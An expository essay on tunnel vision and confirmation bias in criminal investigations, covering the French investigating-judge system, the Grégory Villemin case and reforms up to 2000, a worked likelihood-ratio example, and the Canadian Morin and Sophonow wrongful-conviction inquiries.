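# Tunnel vision in single-investigator systems and the Outreau affair

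## The investigating judge, tunnel vision and confirmation bias

Tunnel vision in criminal justice occurs when investigators focus on one suspect or theory and look for and interpret evidence only in that light. It can affect one detective or a whole institution. In France, a single magistrate, the investigating judge (juge d'instruction), leads the inquiry into the most serious crimes and has a legal duty to look for evidence of both guilt and innocence. Such an investigation led to the Outreau affair, a child-abuse case in northern France in which thirteen innocent people were tried alongside four adults whose convictions stand.

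Investigating judges handle only a small share of French criminal cases. In 2005 the courts gave about 1.1 million criminal rulings, while investigating judges opened some 33,000 new investigations. But an investigating judge must first investigate every case bound for the assize court (cour d'assises), where judges and jurors try the most serious crimes.

### A French investigation in 2001

A case normally begins with the public prosecutor, who receives the first police reports and asks in writing for a judicial investigation. A victim can also start one with a formal complaint. Prosecutors and judges belong to the same professional body, the magistrature, and share the same recruitment and training, as Champfeu explained in a paper for a United Nations crime-prevention institute in Japan. At this stage there may be no suspect to object. A person whom the judge later treats as a suspect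 can still challenge the early steps as unlawful, but usually has only six months to do so. That time limit comes from *LOI n° 2000-516 du 15 juin 2000* (Journal officiel, 2000), which reshaped much of the procedure just before the Outreau case began.

The investigating judge then takes over. Under article 81 of the code of criminal procedure, the judge takes every investigative step he or she "deems useful for ascertaining the truth" (translation by the law firm French Business Law). The judge summons witnesses, orders searches, appoints experts and brings accusers and accused face to face. The suspect's lawyer, the prosecutor and the civil parties (victims, and associations that join the case on their side) can ask for further steps. The defence must specify the step it wants and, for a hearing, name the person to be heard. If the judge refuses, the defence can appeal to the investigating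 chamber (chambre de l'instruction), a court of three appeal judges, though its president may stop the appeal before the other two see it.

The judge delegates much of the investigative work to the police in writing. Officers may initially hold a suspect for twenty-four hours, and must tell the judge, who supervises the detention, as soon as it begins. In 2001 a lawyer could talk with the suspect at the start of the detention but could not read the file, and so had little basis for objecting.

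The next step is formal investigation (mise en examen), which makes a person an official suspect. The judge needs "serious or concordant" indications that make the person's involvement likely, and must first hear the person or at least offer a hearing, with a lawyer present. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi renforçant la protection de la présomption d'innocence* (2000) sets out a milder option, the status of "assisted witness". An assisted witness has a lawyer and access to the file, and the judge can neither seek their detention nor send them for trial. Judges are supposed to choose formal investigation only when this status is not enough. A suspect who thinks the indications are too weak can ask the investigating chamber to annul the decision.

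From then on, lawyers attend the suspect's interrogations and, under article 120, may ask questions or make "brief observations". The judge decides who speaks when, can end the exchange when he or she feels sufficiently informed, and can block questions that would harm the investigation. The clerk records any such refusal, and lawyers who dispute the written record can have their disagreement added to the file.

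Until the end of 2000 the investigating judge could also detain the suspect. Since January 2001 the investigating judge has had to ask the liberty and custody judge (juge des libertés et de la détention, or JLD), who in 2001 was a senior judge of the same court. The JLD decides after the prosecutor argues and the suspect and the lawyer respond. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Houillon, 2006), the report of the parliamentary inquiry into Outreau, describes the rules in detail. In a serious-crime case the first order lasts up to a year, and the JLD can then extend it by up to six months at a time. A detained suspect may ask for release at any time. The investigating judge can grant the request alone but cannot refuse it alone, and must instead pass it to the JLD, who has three working days to decide and need not hold a hearing. The suspect can appeal against detention to the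 investigating chamber.

When the judge considers the investigation finished, the parties are notified and have twenty days to ask for more steps or to claim that earlier ones were void. The prosecutor gives a written opinion, and the judge then dismisses the case or sends it to trial. Before 2001, an investigating judge could not send anyone to the assize court without the appeal court examining the case a second time. The new article 181, as published in the Journal officiel, removed that automatic second examination and left the decision with the investigating judge, subject to appeal. If the accused appeals, the court must rule within four months, otherwise an accused in custody is released. Once the order is final, it cures any procedural defects in the file, so the defence can no longer raise them.

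### One person on both sides

The law of June 2000 also added a sentence to article 81: "Il instruit à charge et à décharge." This requires the judge to look for evidence that clears the suspect as well as evidence that incriminates him.

Nobody can investigate without a theory. Deciding which house to search, whom to call first and what to ask an expert requires some idea of what happened. The judge has to form that idea and then work just as hard to disprove it, after months of effort spent on it. Critics of the office called this position untenable and used the word "schizophrenia"; Houillon set out their case before answering it. A commission led by the law professor Mireille Delmas-Marty had made the same objection in 1990.

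Houillon replied that it is wrong to claim that investigating judges investigate only against the suspect, because they dismissed 8,294 of the 34,839 cases they finished in 2003 (about 24 percent, although his report prints 20). This is evidence against the word "only" but shows little else, because judges also dismiss cases in which no culprit was found, and a judge who dismisses one case in four may have investigated only against the suspect in the other three.

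In a two-party system, such as the English or Canadian one, the police and prosecutor build the case against the accused, the defence gathers its own evidence, and a judge or jury who took no part in the investigation decides between them. This adversarial challenge means that neither side is solely responsible for doubting its own theory, because an opponent has an interest in defeating it and the legal means to try. One of Houillon's main objections was that poor defendants can rarely pay for a counter-investigation. He cited the investigating judge Gilbert Thiel on a baggage handler at Roissy airport whose relatives had falsely accused him of terrorism, and who might not have been cleared if his own lawyers had had to find the proof. Having an opponent also does not prevent the prosecution's own view from narrowing. According to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Understanding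 Tunnel Vision*, Canadian prosecutors typically receive a finished file of evidence against the accused and do not usually receive evidence that points to other suspects.

### Five errors in one small case

Psychologists have several names for the ways an honest investigator goes wrong, and people often use them interchangeably. An invented case helps to separate them. Somebody has emptied the cash box of a village sports club. Four people have a key. A neighbour tells the investigator she saw one of them, the treasurer, at the clubhouse that night.

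Tunnel vision has set in once the investigator stops looking at the other three suspects, and nobody asks where they were or checks their bank accounts. A heavy caseload may be enough to cause this, even without prejudice. The Canadian prosecutors' chapter stresses that people short of time settle for a satisfactory answer over the best one.

Confirmation bias is a person's tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. An investigator who already suspects a treasurer may take his sweating during an interview as a sign of guilt, but would have taken calm as the sign of a practised liar. Legal scholars usually count confirmation bias as an ingredient of tunnel vision, but tunnel vision can occur without it. An overworked investigator may read the evidence on the treasurer fairly and still never look at anyone else.

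In *R. v. Iskander*, a 2017 sexual-assault case in Alberta summarised by the Public Prosecution Service of Canada, the lead detective had written that the accused was giving people in his church community "false information". When asked in court what he meant, the detective conceded that witnesses had told him the accused was saying he was innocent. The judge found tunnel vision. The dispute was over whether the alleged acts had happened at all, so the fixed idea was that a crime had occurred, not that a particular person had committed it.

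Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or judgement to draw later estimates towards it, even when it carries no information, and it can occur without a suspect. For example, the club's president guesses, without counting, that the box held 9,000 euros. The receipts point to about 4,000, but the investigator has heard the guess and writes down 6,000.

An order effect is a difference in the conclusion caused only by the order in which the evidence is read. Two colleagues might read the same file on the treasurer, one starting with the neighbour's statement and ending with the treasurer's alibi, the other in the opposite order, and disagree about whether to search his house. The effect is visible only when they compare conclusions, because each of them, alone, would feel that the evidence had settled the matter.

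Then the neighbour calls back to say she had the wrong evening. The investigator stays as sure as before, since by now "everything else fits", even though the sweating and the shaky alibi looked suspicious largely because of what the neighbour had said. This is belief perseverance, in which a belief survives after its original grounds have gone.

### The likelihood ratio

Investigators can still be right to concentrate on a strong suspect. In *R. v. Richards* (2015), another Alberta case in the Canadian chapter, the police had not devoted their full resources to several leads, but the judge rejected the claim of tunnel vision. Probability theory supplies a test for distinguishing sensible focus from bias.

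The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if the suspect is guilty, divided by the probability of finding it if he is innocent:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | guilty) / P(evidence | innocent)

Above one, the evidence counts against him; below one, it counts for him; at one, it is worthless either way. The ratio multiplies the odds of guilt:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

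Suppose that one of the four key-holders took the money and that, leaving the neighbour aside, nothing yet singles out the treasurer. The odds that he did it are 1 to 3. The investigator then learns that he deposited 4,000 euros in cash at his bank the next morning. If a guilty treasurer would do that 30 percent of the time and an innocent one 2 percent, the likelihood ratio is 15 and the odds rise to 5 to 1. It is now reasonable for the investigator to spend most of the week on the treasurer.

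The sweating barely changes the odds of guilt. Perhaps 80 percent of guilty people sweat in such an interview, but so do 70 percent of innocent ones, so the ratio is 8/7 and the odds rise from 5 to about 5.7. On the same figures, calm would have a ratio of 20/30, or two thirds, and should lower the odds from 5 to about 3.3. Whatever the numbers, if a reaction is more probable under guilt than under innocence, its absence must be less probable under guilt, because the probabilities of the reaction and its absence add up to one. An investigator who counts both sweating and calm against the treasurer has made an arithmetic error, which is about the clearest sign of confirmation bias.

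The same arithmetic applies to the other errors. The president's guess was equally likely whatever the box held, so its likelihood ratio is one and it should not change the odds. The order of multiplication does not affect the product, so two readers who weigh the same evidence correctly cannot reach different conclusions merely because they read the file in a different order. If the neighbour's sighting multiplied the odds by six, her retraction should divide them by six, and the investigator should re-examine anything that seemed damning only because of her account.

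Tunnel vision leads to errors in the bottom half of the fraction, the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent. The figure of 2 percent was a guess about innocent people, and an investigator can check it only by looking at some. If the club had paid its committee members' expenses in cash that week, an innocent treasurer might also have made such a deposit 30 percent of the time. The ratio would then be 1 instead of 15, and the best evidence in the file would not support guilt at all. An investigator who never opened the other three accounts would not find this out. Looking for evidence "à décharge" is therefore fair to the suspect and also necessary for the judge to know how strong the evidence "à charge" is.

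In a real investigation, hardly anyone can put reliable numbers on these probabilities, and pieces of evidence are seldom independent. For example, a second witness who has talked to the first adds much less than the first did. Even without numbers, investigators can usefully ask how often a piece of evidence would turn up if the suspect were innocent.

The same reasoning applies to a second judge's approval. By Houillon's figures, liberty and custody judges (JLDs) ordered detention 19,534 times in 2001 and left 1,708 people free, a detention rate of 92.0 percent. He warned that the requests may simply have been justified, and the rate alone cannot show whether they were. But the JLDs refused only about eight requests in every hundred. If twenty of those hundred had rested on weak files, at least twelve weak requests would have been approved, and approval would have been at most 1.7 times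 as likely for a sound file as for a weak one.

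## The Grégory Villemin case and the first attempts at reform, 1984–2000

On 16 October 1984, searchers found the body of four-year-old Grégory Villemin, his hands and feet tied, in the river Vologne in the Vosges, in eastern France. For three years his family had been getting anonymous letters and telephone calls from someone who knew a great deal about them, and a final letter claimed the murder as revenge. No court has convicted anyone of the murder.

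The case went to Jean-Michel Lambert, an investigating judge in his early thirties at the court in Épinal, who worked on it alone. By the following summer he had charged two people with the murder, a cousin of the boy's father and then the boy's mother. The cousin died before he could be tried, and a court cleared the mother more than seven years after she was charged.

### The charge against Bernard Laroche

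Handwriting experts thought that Bernard Laroche, the cousin, could have written the letters, but the accusation that put him in prison came from his wife's fifteen-year-old sister. According to the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n°181 du 19 février 2019 (18-83.360)* (2019), a ruling by France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, gendarmes questioned her as a witness from 3 p.m. on 1 November and for another four hours the next morning. They then took her into custody, and the judge let them hold her for a further day. She told them that she was in the car when Laroche drove the boy away, and that Laroche came back to the car without him.

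Lambert charged Laroche on 5 November and jailed him the same day. The girl went home to her family and soon withdrew the accusation, saying that the gendarmes had forced it out of her. In 2017 one of her cousins told police that relatives had beaten her to make her retract. She called him a liar and has stood by the retraction.

Murielle Bolle's retraction does little to show whether her accusation was true and withdrawn under pressure from relatives, or false and produced by pressure from gendarmes, because the two would look much the same on paper. An exact record of the questions could have helped, as could some detail in her account that the gendarmes did not already know and could check, such as the movements of Laroche's car. No rule in 1984 required them to record the interviews. In 2020 the Paris appeal court held that her detention had been unconstitutional and struck from the file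 what she had said in custody. Her statements outside custody remain in the file, including accusations that she later withdrew.

The investigation also lost its first handwriting reports when the appeal court in Nancy annulled them over a procedural error. Lambert released Laroche on 4 February 1985, after three months in prison, but Laroche remained charged.

Poor procedure explains this episode better than fixation on a suspect does, since a judge who could see only one culprit would hardly have released him. Lambert jailed Laroche largely on the word of a frightened teenager. Mistakes in the paperwork then invalidated reports whether or not they were sound, so a later judge could not weigh them for or against Laroche.

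On 29 March 1985 Grégory's father, Jean-Marie Villemin, shot Laroche dead, as he had told reporters he would. The Independent reported in December 1993 that a jury in Dijon had sentenced Villemin to five years, one of them suspended, although the prosecutor had asked for ten. The press contributed more to this death than to the arrest. Newspapers and broadcasters had repeated the accusation for months, including the weeks when Laroche was back at home and the court had no plan to try him. Laroche was never tried and is still presumed innocent.

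His widow, children and parents-in-law sued the state. They alleged that information had been leaked to journalists, that serious procedural faults had led to the arrest, and that investigators had transcribed 78 telephone calls, including some with their lawyers. The Paris appeal court rejected the claim in 1999. It accepted that there had been lapses, such as an oral authorisation to the gendarmes that the judge never confirmed in writing, but thought they had not affected the substance of the case. It also held that the girl's statements had justified the arrest when Lambert made it, and that nobody had shown that the leaks came from court staff.

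The Cour de cassation (2001) overturned that decision because the Paris judges had used the wrong test, looking for personal malice or an error so crude that no normally careful magistrate would have made it. The higher court held that gross fault (faute lourde) covers any failing, shown by one fact "or a series of facts", that reveals the justice system's inability to do its job. It did not decide whether there had been such a fault, and sent the case to the appeal court in Versailles. The new definition matters for tunnel vision because an institution can go badly wrong through a series of small decisions, none of which would look outrageous on its own.

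### The case against the mother

By the time Laroche died, the investigation had already turned toward Grégory's mother, Christine Villemin. Lambert had taken the case away from the gendarmes in February 1985 and given it to the judicial police. On 25 March, new handwriting experts named Christine as the likely author of the letters. In July Lambert charged her with murdering her son and jailed her. She was pregnant and went on hunger strike for eleven days. The Nancy appeal court then released her, citing flimsy evidence and the lack of a coherent motive.

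Seventeen months later, in December 1986, the same appeal court sent her for trial. The Cour de cassation overturned that order in March 1987 and moved the case to Dijon, where it took another six years to end. On 3 February 1993, the Dijon court dismissed the case for a total absence of charges, in a 93-page ruling that reviewed the evidence for and against her. Nundy (1993) noted in *Mother cleared in 'little Gregory' murder case* that people had expected the outcome since a prosecutor's report the year before.

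The investigators read too much into the handwriting. Frédéric Berna, a lawyer for a later suspect, said in Boursorama's *Affaire Grégory* in May 2026 that the experts in the case had between them identified more than twenty different people as having written the letters. He has a client to defend, and some of those opinions were surely more tentative than others. But if he is roughly right, and as many as three people wrote the letters, then at least seventeen of twenty identifications were wrong, and an expert's finding against any one person was weak evidence. Lambert could not have known the final count in 1985, but he knew that experts had identified Laroche a few months earlier and were now identifying someone else, which was a reason to trust the method less. Instead, the new opinion helped support a murder charge against Grégory's mother, who had no apparent motive.

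The case against the mother is closer to tunnel vision than anything in the Laroche episode, and more than one judge was involved. Three appeal judges of the chambre d'accusation, the forerunner of the investigating chamber, issued the order of December 1986. Their compulsory second examination of the case repeated the error. Press pressure was intense by then, but it is hard to call it the cause, because the most notorious article appeared after Lambert had charged the mother. In that article, published in *Libération* on 17 July 1985, the novelist Marguerite Duras treated the mother's guilt as a fact.

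### The second judge's notebooks

In Dijon, Maurice Simon, the president of the chambre d'accusation, led the investigation from June 1987 until illness stopped him in 1990. He kept private notebooks, five of which his son handed to the courts in 2016, more than twenty years after Simon's death. They give a rare view of what an investigating magistrate thought while he worked.

Simon called the family of Laroche's young sister-in-law "voyous" (thugs). In September 1988, after a prosecutor told him that the justice ministry wanted the mother's case dismissed quickly, he wrote that the real culprits were Laroche and those around him and that politicians were protecting them. No court has made such a finding. He also recorded a second-hand story that the chief prosecutor in Nancy had once ordered a colleague to cut every mention of Laroche's possible guilt from a written submission. If the story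 is true, someone removed the rival theory before the judges in Nancy decided whether to try the mother, but a diary entry about a conversation about an order is weak evidence.

The sister-in-law asked the courts to annul Simon's work for bias. The Cour de cassation refused, reasoning that he had never voiced these opinions in front of the parties and that courts should not judge a magistrate's private thoughts unless they show in his words or conduct. It found that when he interviewed her in October 1987, he had asked questions both for and against her, as the code requires. He had taken no measures against her afterwards.

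This rule reasonably protects judges' freedom of thought, but it does very little to prevent confirmation bias. A biased investigator can be polite and ask open questions while still choosing leads and interpreting answers according to what he already believes. A suspect would have to identify a particular act that showed prejudice, but the harm may come from a search that the judge never ordered. The interview also took place eleven months before the September 1988 entry, so it is weak evidence of how Simon worked after writing it. Another judge presided when the court cleared the mother.

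### The case since 1993

The Dijon court reopened the case in 2000 and closed it again in 2001, then reopened it in December 2008 for DNA tests. In 2010 it ordered further tests, including an analysis of a long hair from the boy's trousers, a search for pressure marks on the letter claiming responsibility for the murder, and a study of the recorded voices. In 2012 it added tests on his clothes and shoes. The DNA tests were inconclusive.

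In 2017 the court charged the boy's great-aunt, her husband and Laroche's sister-in-law in connection with the abduction. All three denied involvement, and the charges were set aside in 2018, those against the couple on procedural grounds. Lambert took his own life in July 2017, leaving a letter about the pressure the reopened case had put on him.

The great-aunt, now in her eighties, faced a new charge of criminal conspiracy in October 2025, after an expert attributed the letter claiming the murder to her. She denies any part in the boy's death. The investigating chamber in Dijon ended that charge on 15 July 2026, according to L'Internaute's *Affaire Grégory* (2026). Her lawyer explained in Brut's *Affaire Grégory* that the alleged acts belonged to a middle category of offence and that the time limit for prosecuting them had run out. The ruling did not decide who wrote the letter, and she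 is presumed innocent. The parents' lawyer said that they were waiting for results from DNA tests and stylometry, the statistical comparison of writing styles, and that the court could then consider charges for crimes still within the time limit. Given more than twenty conflicting identifications, if Berna's count is right, a stylometric match would need a known error rate before it could count as strong evidence.

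The suspicion of the 1980s has also persisted. On 12 October, Chauvin (2026) reported in *Affaire Grégory* that Christine Villemin was suing a former journalist for public defamation.

### Panels that never sat

Parliament first tried to end the investigating judge's isolation with a law of 10 December 1985, championed by the justice minister, Robert Badinter. The law would have given the main decisions in an investigation, including detention, to panels of three judges. It came five months after Lambert had jailed Christine Villemin and was meant to stop one magistrate, often a young one, from holding so much power over a suspect. The panels were to start work in March 1988, but the courts did not have enough judges to staff them, and a new parliamentary majority repealed the law at the end of 1987. Its substitute, a panel of three judges that would rule only on detention, never sat either,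 and parliament abandoned it in July 1989.

Colleagues might well have spared Lambert some procedural mistakes. It is less clear whether they would have doubted the handwriting evidence, since people who read the same reports can easily make the same error. Three judges in Nancy read the file and sent the mother for trial.

### The two laws of 1993

Parliament passed the law of 4 January 1993 a month before the Dijon court cleared Christine Villemin. The law replaced the term for a charge, "inculpation", which sounded to the public like a finding of guilt, with "mise en examen" (formal investigation). It gave suspects in police custody the right to see a lawyer. It also gave the defence the right to request investigative steps and apply for the annulment of flawed ones, without waiting for a judge or prosecutor to act. Finally, it took the power to detain away from the investigating judge.

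That last change lasted a few months. The new majority elected in March 1993 began rewriting the law. On 13 July, the Senate adopted the final text of the *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi n° 93-2 du 4 janvier 1993* (Sénat, 1993). The resulting law of 24 August returned the power to order detention to the investigating judge and made suspects wait until the twentieth hour of custody to see a lawyer.

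Both laws tried to repair the damage that press coverage does to people whom no court has convicted. *Le respect de la présomption d'innocence et le secret de l'enquête* (Larché, 1994) records Senate hearings on the subject, at which the Villemins appeared. The law professor Jean Pradel told the senators that the secrecy of investigations survived only in small cases that interested nobody. The secrecy rule bound judges, police, experts and lawyers, but not witnesses, suspects, victims or journalists. Under the new provisions, a civil judge could order a correction when a publication presented a suspect as guilty, and a person whose case was dismissed could ask the court to publish that decision. A cleared suspect also had three months after the dismissal to demand that the press publish a reply.

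Only the civil judge's order could have come in time to help Laroche. The other remedies depended on a dismissal. Laroche died without one, and Christine Villemin obtained hers seven and a half years after her arrest.

### The law of June 2000

Parliament tried in 1985, 1987 and January 1993 to stop the investigating judge from deciding alone on pretrial detention, but reversed itself each time. The law of 15 June 2000 made the change last by giving the decision to a liberty and custody judge (JLD). Small courts could find one judge much more easily than the three that earlier plans had required. In 1990 the commission led by Mireille Delmas-Marty had proposed going further and abolishing the investigating judge, but parliament kept the post.

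Other parts of the law addressed weaknesses that the Vosges case had exposed. Suspects could now see a lawyer from the start of police custody, and police had to film their interviews with minors in custody. The law also extended the status of assisted witness as an alternative to a charge. People convicted by an assize court could appeal for the first time.

Had these changes applied in 1984 and 1985, they would have helped unevenly. The gendarmes questioned Laroche's sister-in-law for hours as a witness before taking her into custody, and neither the camera nor the lawyer would have been present for that questioning. A JLD deciding on 5 November 1984 would have seen her accusation and no retraction, and would probably have jailed Laroche too. The mother might have fared better, since the appeal judges who freed her after eleven days had quickly seen how little evidence there was against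 her. But a JLD would have had to rely on a file that, under the new law, a single investigating judge still compiled.

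## Canadian inquiries into wrongful convictions, 1998 to today

The French reforms of 1985 to 2000 tried to keep one magistrate from holding too much power. Canada had no such magistrate, since its adversarial system sets a prosecutor (the Crown) against the defence. Three public inquiries between 1998 and 2006 still blamed tunnel vision for wrongful murder convictions, and treated it as a fault of institutions as well as of individual detectives.

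### Guy Paul Morin

Nine-year-old Christine Jessop disappeared from her home in Queensville, Ontario, on 3 October 1984. Her body was found on 31 December, 56 kilometres away. Police arrested her neighbour, Guy Paul Morin, who was 25 and had no criminal record. A jury acquitted him in 1986, the prosecution won a new trial on appeal, and a second jury convicted him in 1992. DNA evidence proved his innocence in January 1995. Ontario then asked Fred Kaufman, a former Quebec appeal judge, to find out what had gone wrong. He heard 120 witnesses over 146 days. The *Executive Summary* of the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin (1998) sets out his findings.

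Suspicion began on 14 February 1985, when the girl's mother and brother told two detectives that Morin was a "weird-type guy" who played the clarinet. Five days later one of the detectives wrote "suspect Morin" in his notes. On 22 February they interviewed Morin with a hidden recorder, but lost half the conversation because they did not know they had to turn the tape over. They thought it odd that he said "otherwise I'm innocent", and that he described the body as lying across the Ravenshoe Road, a name that local people knew but the detectives did not. Kaufman accepted that officers may follow hunches. But none of this was hard evidence, and he found that the two detectives had settled on Morin as their suspect, perhaps without realising how firmly.

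A laboratory analyst then compared Morin's hair with a dark hair from the girl's necklace while the detectives watched, and overstated her conclusion to them. Kaufman thought Morin might never have been arrested if the analyst had explained the limits of the comparison. Two of the girl's classmates also turned out to have similar hair.

Morin's time card showed that he left work at 3.32 p.m. The detectives' own test drive took 42 minutes, so he could not have been home before 4.14. The girl's mother and brother had told police that they got back at 4.10 and found her gone. On those times, Morin had no opportunity to take her.

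The detectives had some reason to doubt the 4.10 figure. The brother's dentist and the receptionist said the family had left their office at 4.20. The drive took fourteen minutes, so the family would have been home at 4.34, giving Morin up to twenty minutes. Checking this was ordinary police work, and Kaufman allowed that the later time may have been right. But on 6 March the detectives spent two and a half hours with the mother and brother, told them their times were wrong, and suggested the kitchen clock might have been slow, though they did not believe this themselves. They kept no detailed notes. At the second trial the mother put her return at 4.30 or later. She also testified that she had thrown the faulty clock away, but a later television re-enactment showed it still hanging in the house. At the inquiry she and her son went back to 4.10.

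The jury therefore heard two accounts of the later time that looked independent, but the mother's had largely come from the dentist's office through the detectives, so it added very little to the dentist's. Kaufman warned that evidence gathered this way can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Other evidence that did not fit the case against Morin had little effect. An FBI profiler's description of the likely killer did not closely resemble him. The police published an altered version, keeping the traits that matched Morin and changing or leaving out the rest. One detective told Kaufman that the police would probably have looked elsewhere if the profile had said the killer was a woman.

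By the second trial the prosecution was also relying heavily on Morin's manner. A fellow band member testified that the subject of the girl's death had seemed to upset him in February 1985, and that in April he had talked about it without enough feeling. The prosecution came close to treating both emotion and the lack of it as signs of guilt. The Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin noted that the first prosecutor had called few witnesses of this kind and had not used the phrase "consciousness of guilt" in his closing speech. Several of the new witnesses had remembered important details only after the acquittal. One policeman claimed that his dog had detected the girl's scent in Morin's car on the night of the search, but his careful notes from the time mentioned neither the car nor the scent.

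According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Morin Inquiry Report*, Kaufman believed that no prosecutor or officer "ever intended to convict an innocent person." He found that the prosecutors sincerely believed Morin was guilty and that this belief sometimes left them unable to judge their own witnesses. By the time of the inquiry, the lead prosecutor at the second trial had accepted that Morin was innocent, but he still believed a fellow prisoner who claimed to have heard Morin confess. Experts had diagnosed the prisoner as a pathological liar, and he had at one point withdrawn the story. Kaufman called the prosecutor's continued belief in him tunnel vision "in the most staggering proportions". He also criticised the police for putting the investigators who developed the best suspect in charge of the investigation, which gave them a professional stake in that suspect's guilt. Many of Kaufman's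 119 recommendations concerned this kind of arrangement, along with interviews, laboratories and jail informants.

### Thomas Sophonow

On 23 December 1981, a man strangled sixteen-year-old Barbara Stoppel in the Winnipeg doughnut shop where she worked. Several witnesses saw him, and a police artist's sketch brought in more than 700 tips. In Manitoba Justice's *Thomas Sophonow Inquiry Report* (2001), Peter Cory, a retired judge of the Supreme Court of Canada, explained how the police came to focus on one suspect.

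The killer had used nylon twine that could have come from either of two companies. One, in Washington State, looked at a sample and said it was theirs. One of its major customers was the electricity company in British Columbia, on Canada's west coast. The other company, Berkley, had a plant in Manitoba itself. Its officials looked at the sample and thought it was not theirs, but said that Berkley put a chemical tracer in its twine and could test for it for 100 dollars. The police never ordered the test. They assumed that the twine, which was in fact Berkley's, came from British Columbia, and they looked for a suspect with links there. Thomas Sophonow lived in Vancouver, resembled the sketch and had come to Winnipeg that day hoping to see his two-year-old daughter.

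Two Winnipeg sergeants questioned Sophonow in Vancouver on 12 March 1982 for about four hours, including breaks, and strip-searched him partway through for no reason that Cory could find. Shortly afterwards, Sophonow showed an undercover officer in his cell the twisting motion that locked the shop door. A prosecutor later called this the most devastating evidence against him. Sophonow said that the sergeants had shown him the movement, and they denied it. Cory concluded that they must have, because the newspapers had not printed the detail and an innocent man had no other way to know it. A jury could not have used that reasoning to decide whether Sophonow was guilty, because it assumes his innocence, but a recording of the interview could have shown whether the sergeants demonstrated the movement.

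The most important eyewitness had chased the killer onto a bridge. In the following weeks he identified two other men, one of them a newspaper reporter, and the police quickly cleared both. On 13 March he failed to pick out Sophonow from a line-up, although Sophonow was the tallest man in it. Two days later the police brought the witness in over unpaid fines. He was carrying a newspaper with Sophonow's photograph in it when he saw Sophonow in the cells and said he recognised him.

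Telephone records showed that Sophonow finished a call to his mother at 7.56 p.m. from a garage where he was having his brakes repaired. Cory thought it very unlikely that he left before 8.00. The police had timed the drive to the doughnut shop at about fourteen minutes, and the killer was inside before 8.20, so Sophonow would have had roughly six minutes to spare. But the police had sealed off the car park and found no car with British Columbia plates, and the killer had run away on foot in the opposite direction. If Sophonow was guilty, he must have parked somewhere else and walked, yet the police never timed that walk. Cory thought tunnel vision was a more likely reason for this than oversight, and he warned that "anyone, police officer, counsel or judge can become infected by this virus."

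Sophonow's first jury could not reach a verdict. Two later juries convicted him, but the Manitoba Court of Appeal overturned both convictions and acquitted him in 1985, after he had spent 45 months in custody. The Winnipeg police announced only in June 2000 that he had not committed the murder.

### Why the defence did not stop it

Morin and Sophonow were both convicted even though their lawyers could challenge the prosecution's case. Supporters of the adversarial system can reply that the contest was unfair, because the defence often lacked information or money.

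Sophonow's case supports the point about information. On the night before his first trial, a witness from the British Columbia electricity company told a junior prosecutor that an approved manufacturer of the twine also operated in Manitoba. The prosecutor did not ask him about it in court, and nobody told the defence. Sophonow's first lawyer did not know that a test existed. His second assumed that the police had done it, and agreed to have the evidence that the twine came from the west read into the record. So the defence conceded a point that a 100-dollar test could have disproved. Lack of money can hardly have been the obstacle, though it would matter a great deal in a case that needed months of private investigation.

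In 1991 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *R. v. Stinchcombe* that prosecutors must disclose all relevant information to the defence. Courts now expect defence lawyers to use that information. In *R. v. Fries* (2017), summarised by the Public Prosecution Service of Canada, the Manitoba Court of Appeal rejected a complaint that police had left exhibits untested, partly because the defence could have asked for the tests. That reasoning is fair when defence lawyers know what the police hold, but being able to ask for tests would not have helped Sophonow.

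Morin's conviction is harder to explain this way. His three lawyers received extensive disclosure before the second trial, and they cross-examined so aggressively that the prosecutors' lawyers later blamed them for alienating the jury. Kaufman thought some of their tactics unwise but found no incompetence or neglect. Disclosure still failed on some important points. Two laboratory analysts knew that fibres used against Morin had been contaminated in their laboratory, but told neither side. A detective had taped an interview that badly undermined a prosecution witness, but neither the prosecutors nor the defence received the tape.

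Full disclosure would have exposed both problems, but it could not have undone the effect of the interview about the kitchen clock. By the time a defence lawyer could question the mother in court, she had already changed her account, and no recording showed how. Police notes only partly make up for a missing recording. *Lessons about Justice from the "Laboratory" of Wrongful Convictions* (Martin, 2004) describes officers preparing their notes together and learning early that consistent accounts help to win convictions. A defence lawyer who receives such notes gets the investigators' theory along with the evidence. Adversarial challenge is therefore much weaker when it begins after the investigation and there is no independent record of how the police obtained their evidence.

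The adversarial system also deserves some credit. Morin's first jury acquitted him, Sophonow's first jury could not reach a verdict, and appeal judges overturned both of Sophonow's convictions. The defence and the prosecution jointly presented the evidence that freed Morin.

### From the inquiries to the prosecutors' rules

In 2006 Antonio Lamer, a former chief justice of Canada, reported on three murder cases in Newfoundland and Labrador. A jury had convicted Gregory Parsons of killing his mother, and DNA evidence later cleared him. Lamer compared that case to a runaway train fuelled by tunnel vision, and he wanted the prosecution service to change its culture. He also examined Randy Druken's conviction, which rested partly on a jail informant, and Ronald Dalton's eight-year wait for an appeal. Bruce MacFarlane, a lawyer who wrote on the causes of wrongful convictions, drew on all three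 Canadian inquiries and an Illinois commission on capital punishment to explain tunnel vision.

Canada's chief prosecutors had already begun to turn the inquiries' findings into guidance. In 2004, the Federal/Provincial/Territorial Heads of Prosecutions Committee completed its *Report of the Working Group on the Prevention of Miscarriages of Justice*. The report has a chapter on tunnel vision, which it defines as a "single minded and overly narrow focus" on a theory that unreasonably colours how people evaluate information and act on it. The definition does not require bad faith, which is consistent with Kaufman's findings.

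The prosecutors revised their advice in 2011. They recommended that the police and the Crown cooperate but keep separate roles, and that a new prosecutor take over after the charge if the first had been heavily involved before it. They also recommended that second opinions be available everywhere, that offices encourage people to argue against the prevailing view, and that police and prosecutors be trained on tunnel vision.

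In 2018 the prosecutors also proposed a formal devil's advocate, who would review a major case on the assumption that the accused was innocent, without discussing it with the prosecution team. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada reports that police forces have used a similar role successfully, though this is weaker evidence than a controlled test. The prosecutors recommended the post only "where resources permit", and they put a similar condition on replacing the first prosecutor. Offices with the heaviest caseloads may therefore go without these safeguards, even though their staff have the least time to question a theory.

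Training on tunnel vision has spread more easily. In a survey for the 2018 report, every police agency that replied covered the subject in its training, as did 75 percent of the prosecution services and half of the police training institutes. But the report also says that education alone cannot prevent tunnel vision, because everyone has the mental habits behind it. Experience does not seem to prevent it either. The prosecutors in the Morin and Sophonow cases, and in three other well-known Canadian wrongful convictions, all had long trial experience. French reformers, by contrast, had worried about the young judge working alone.

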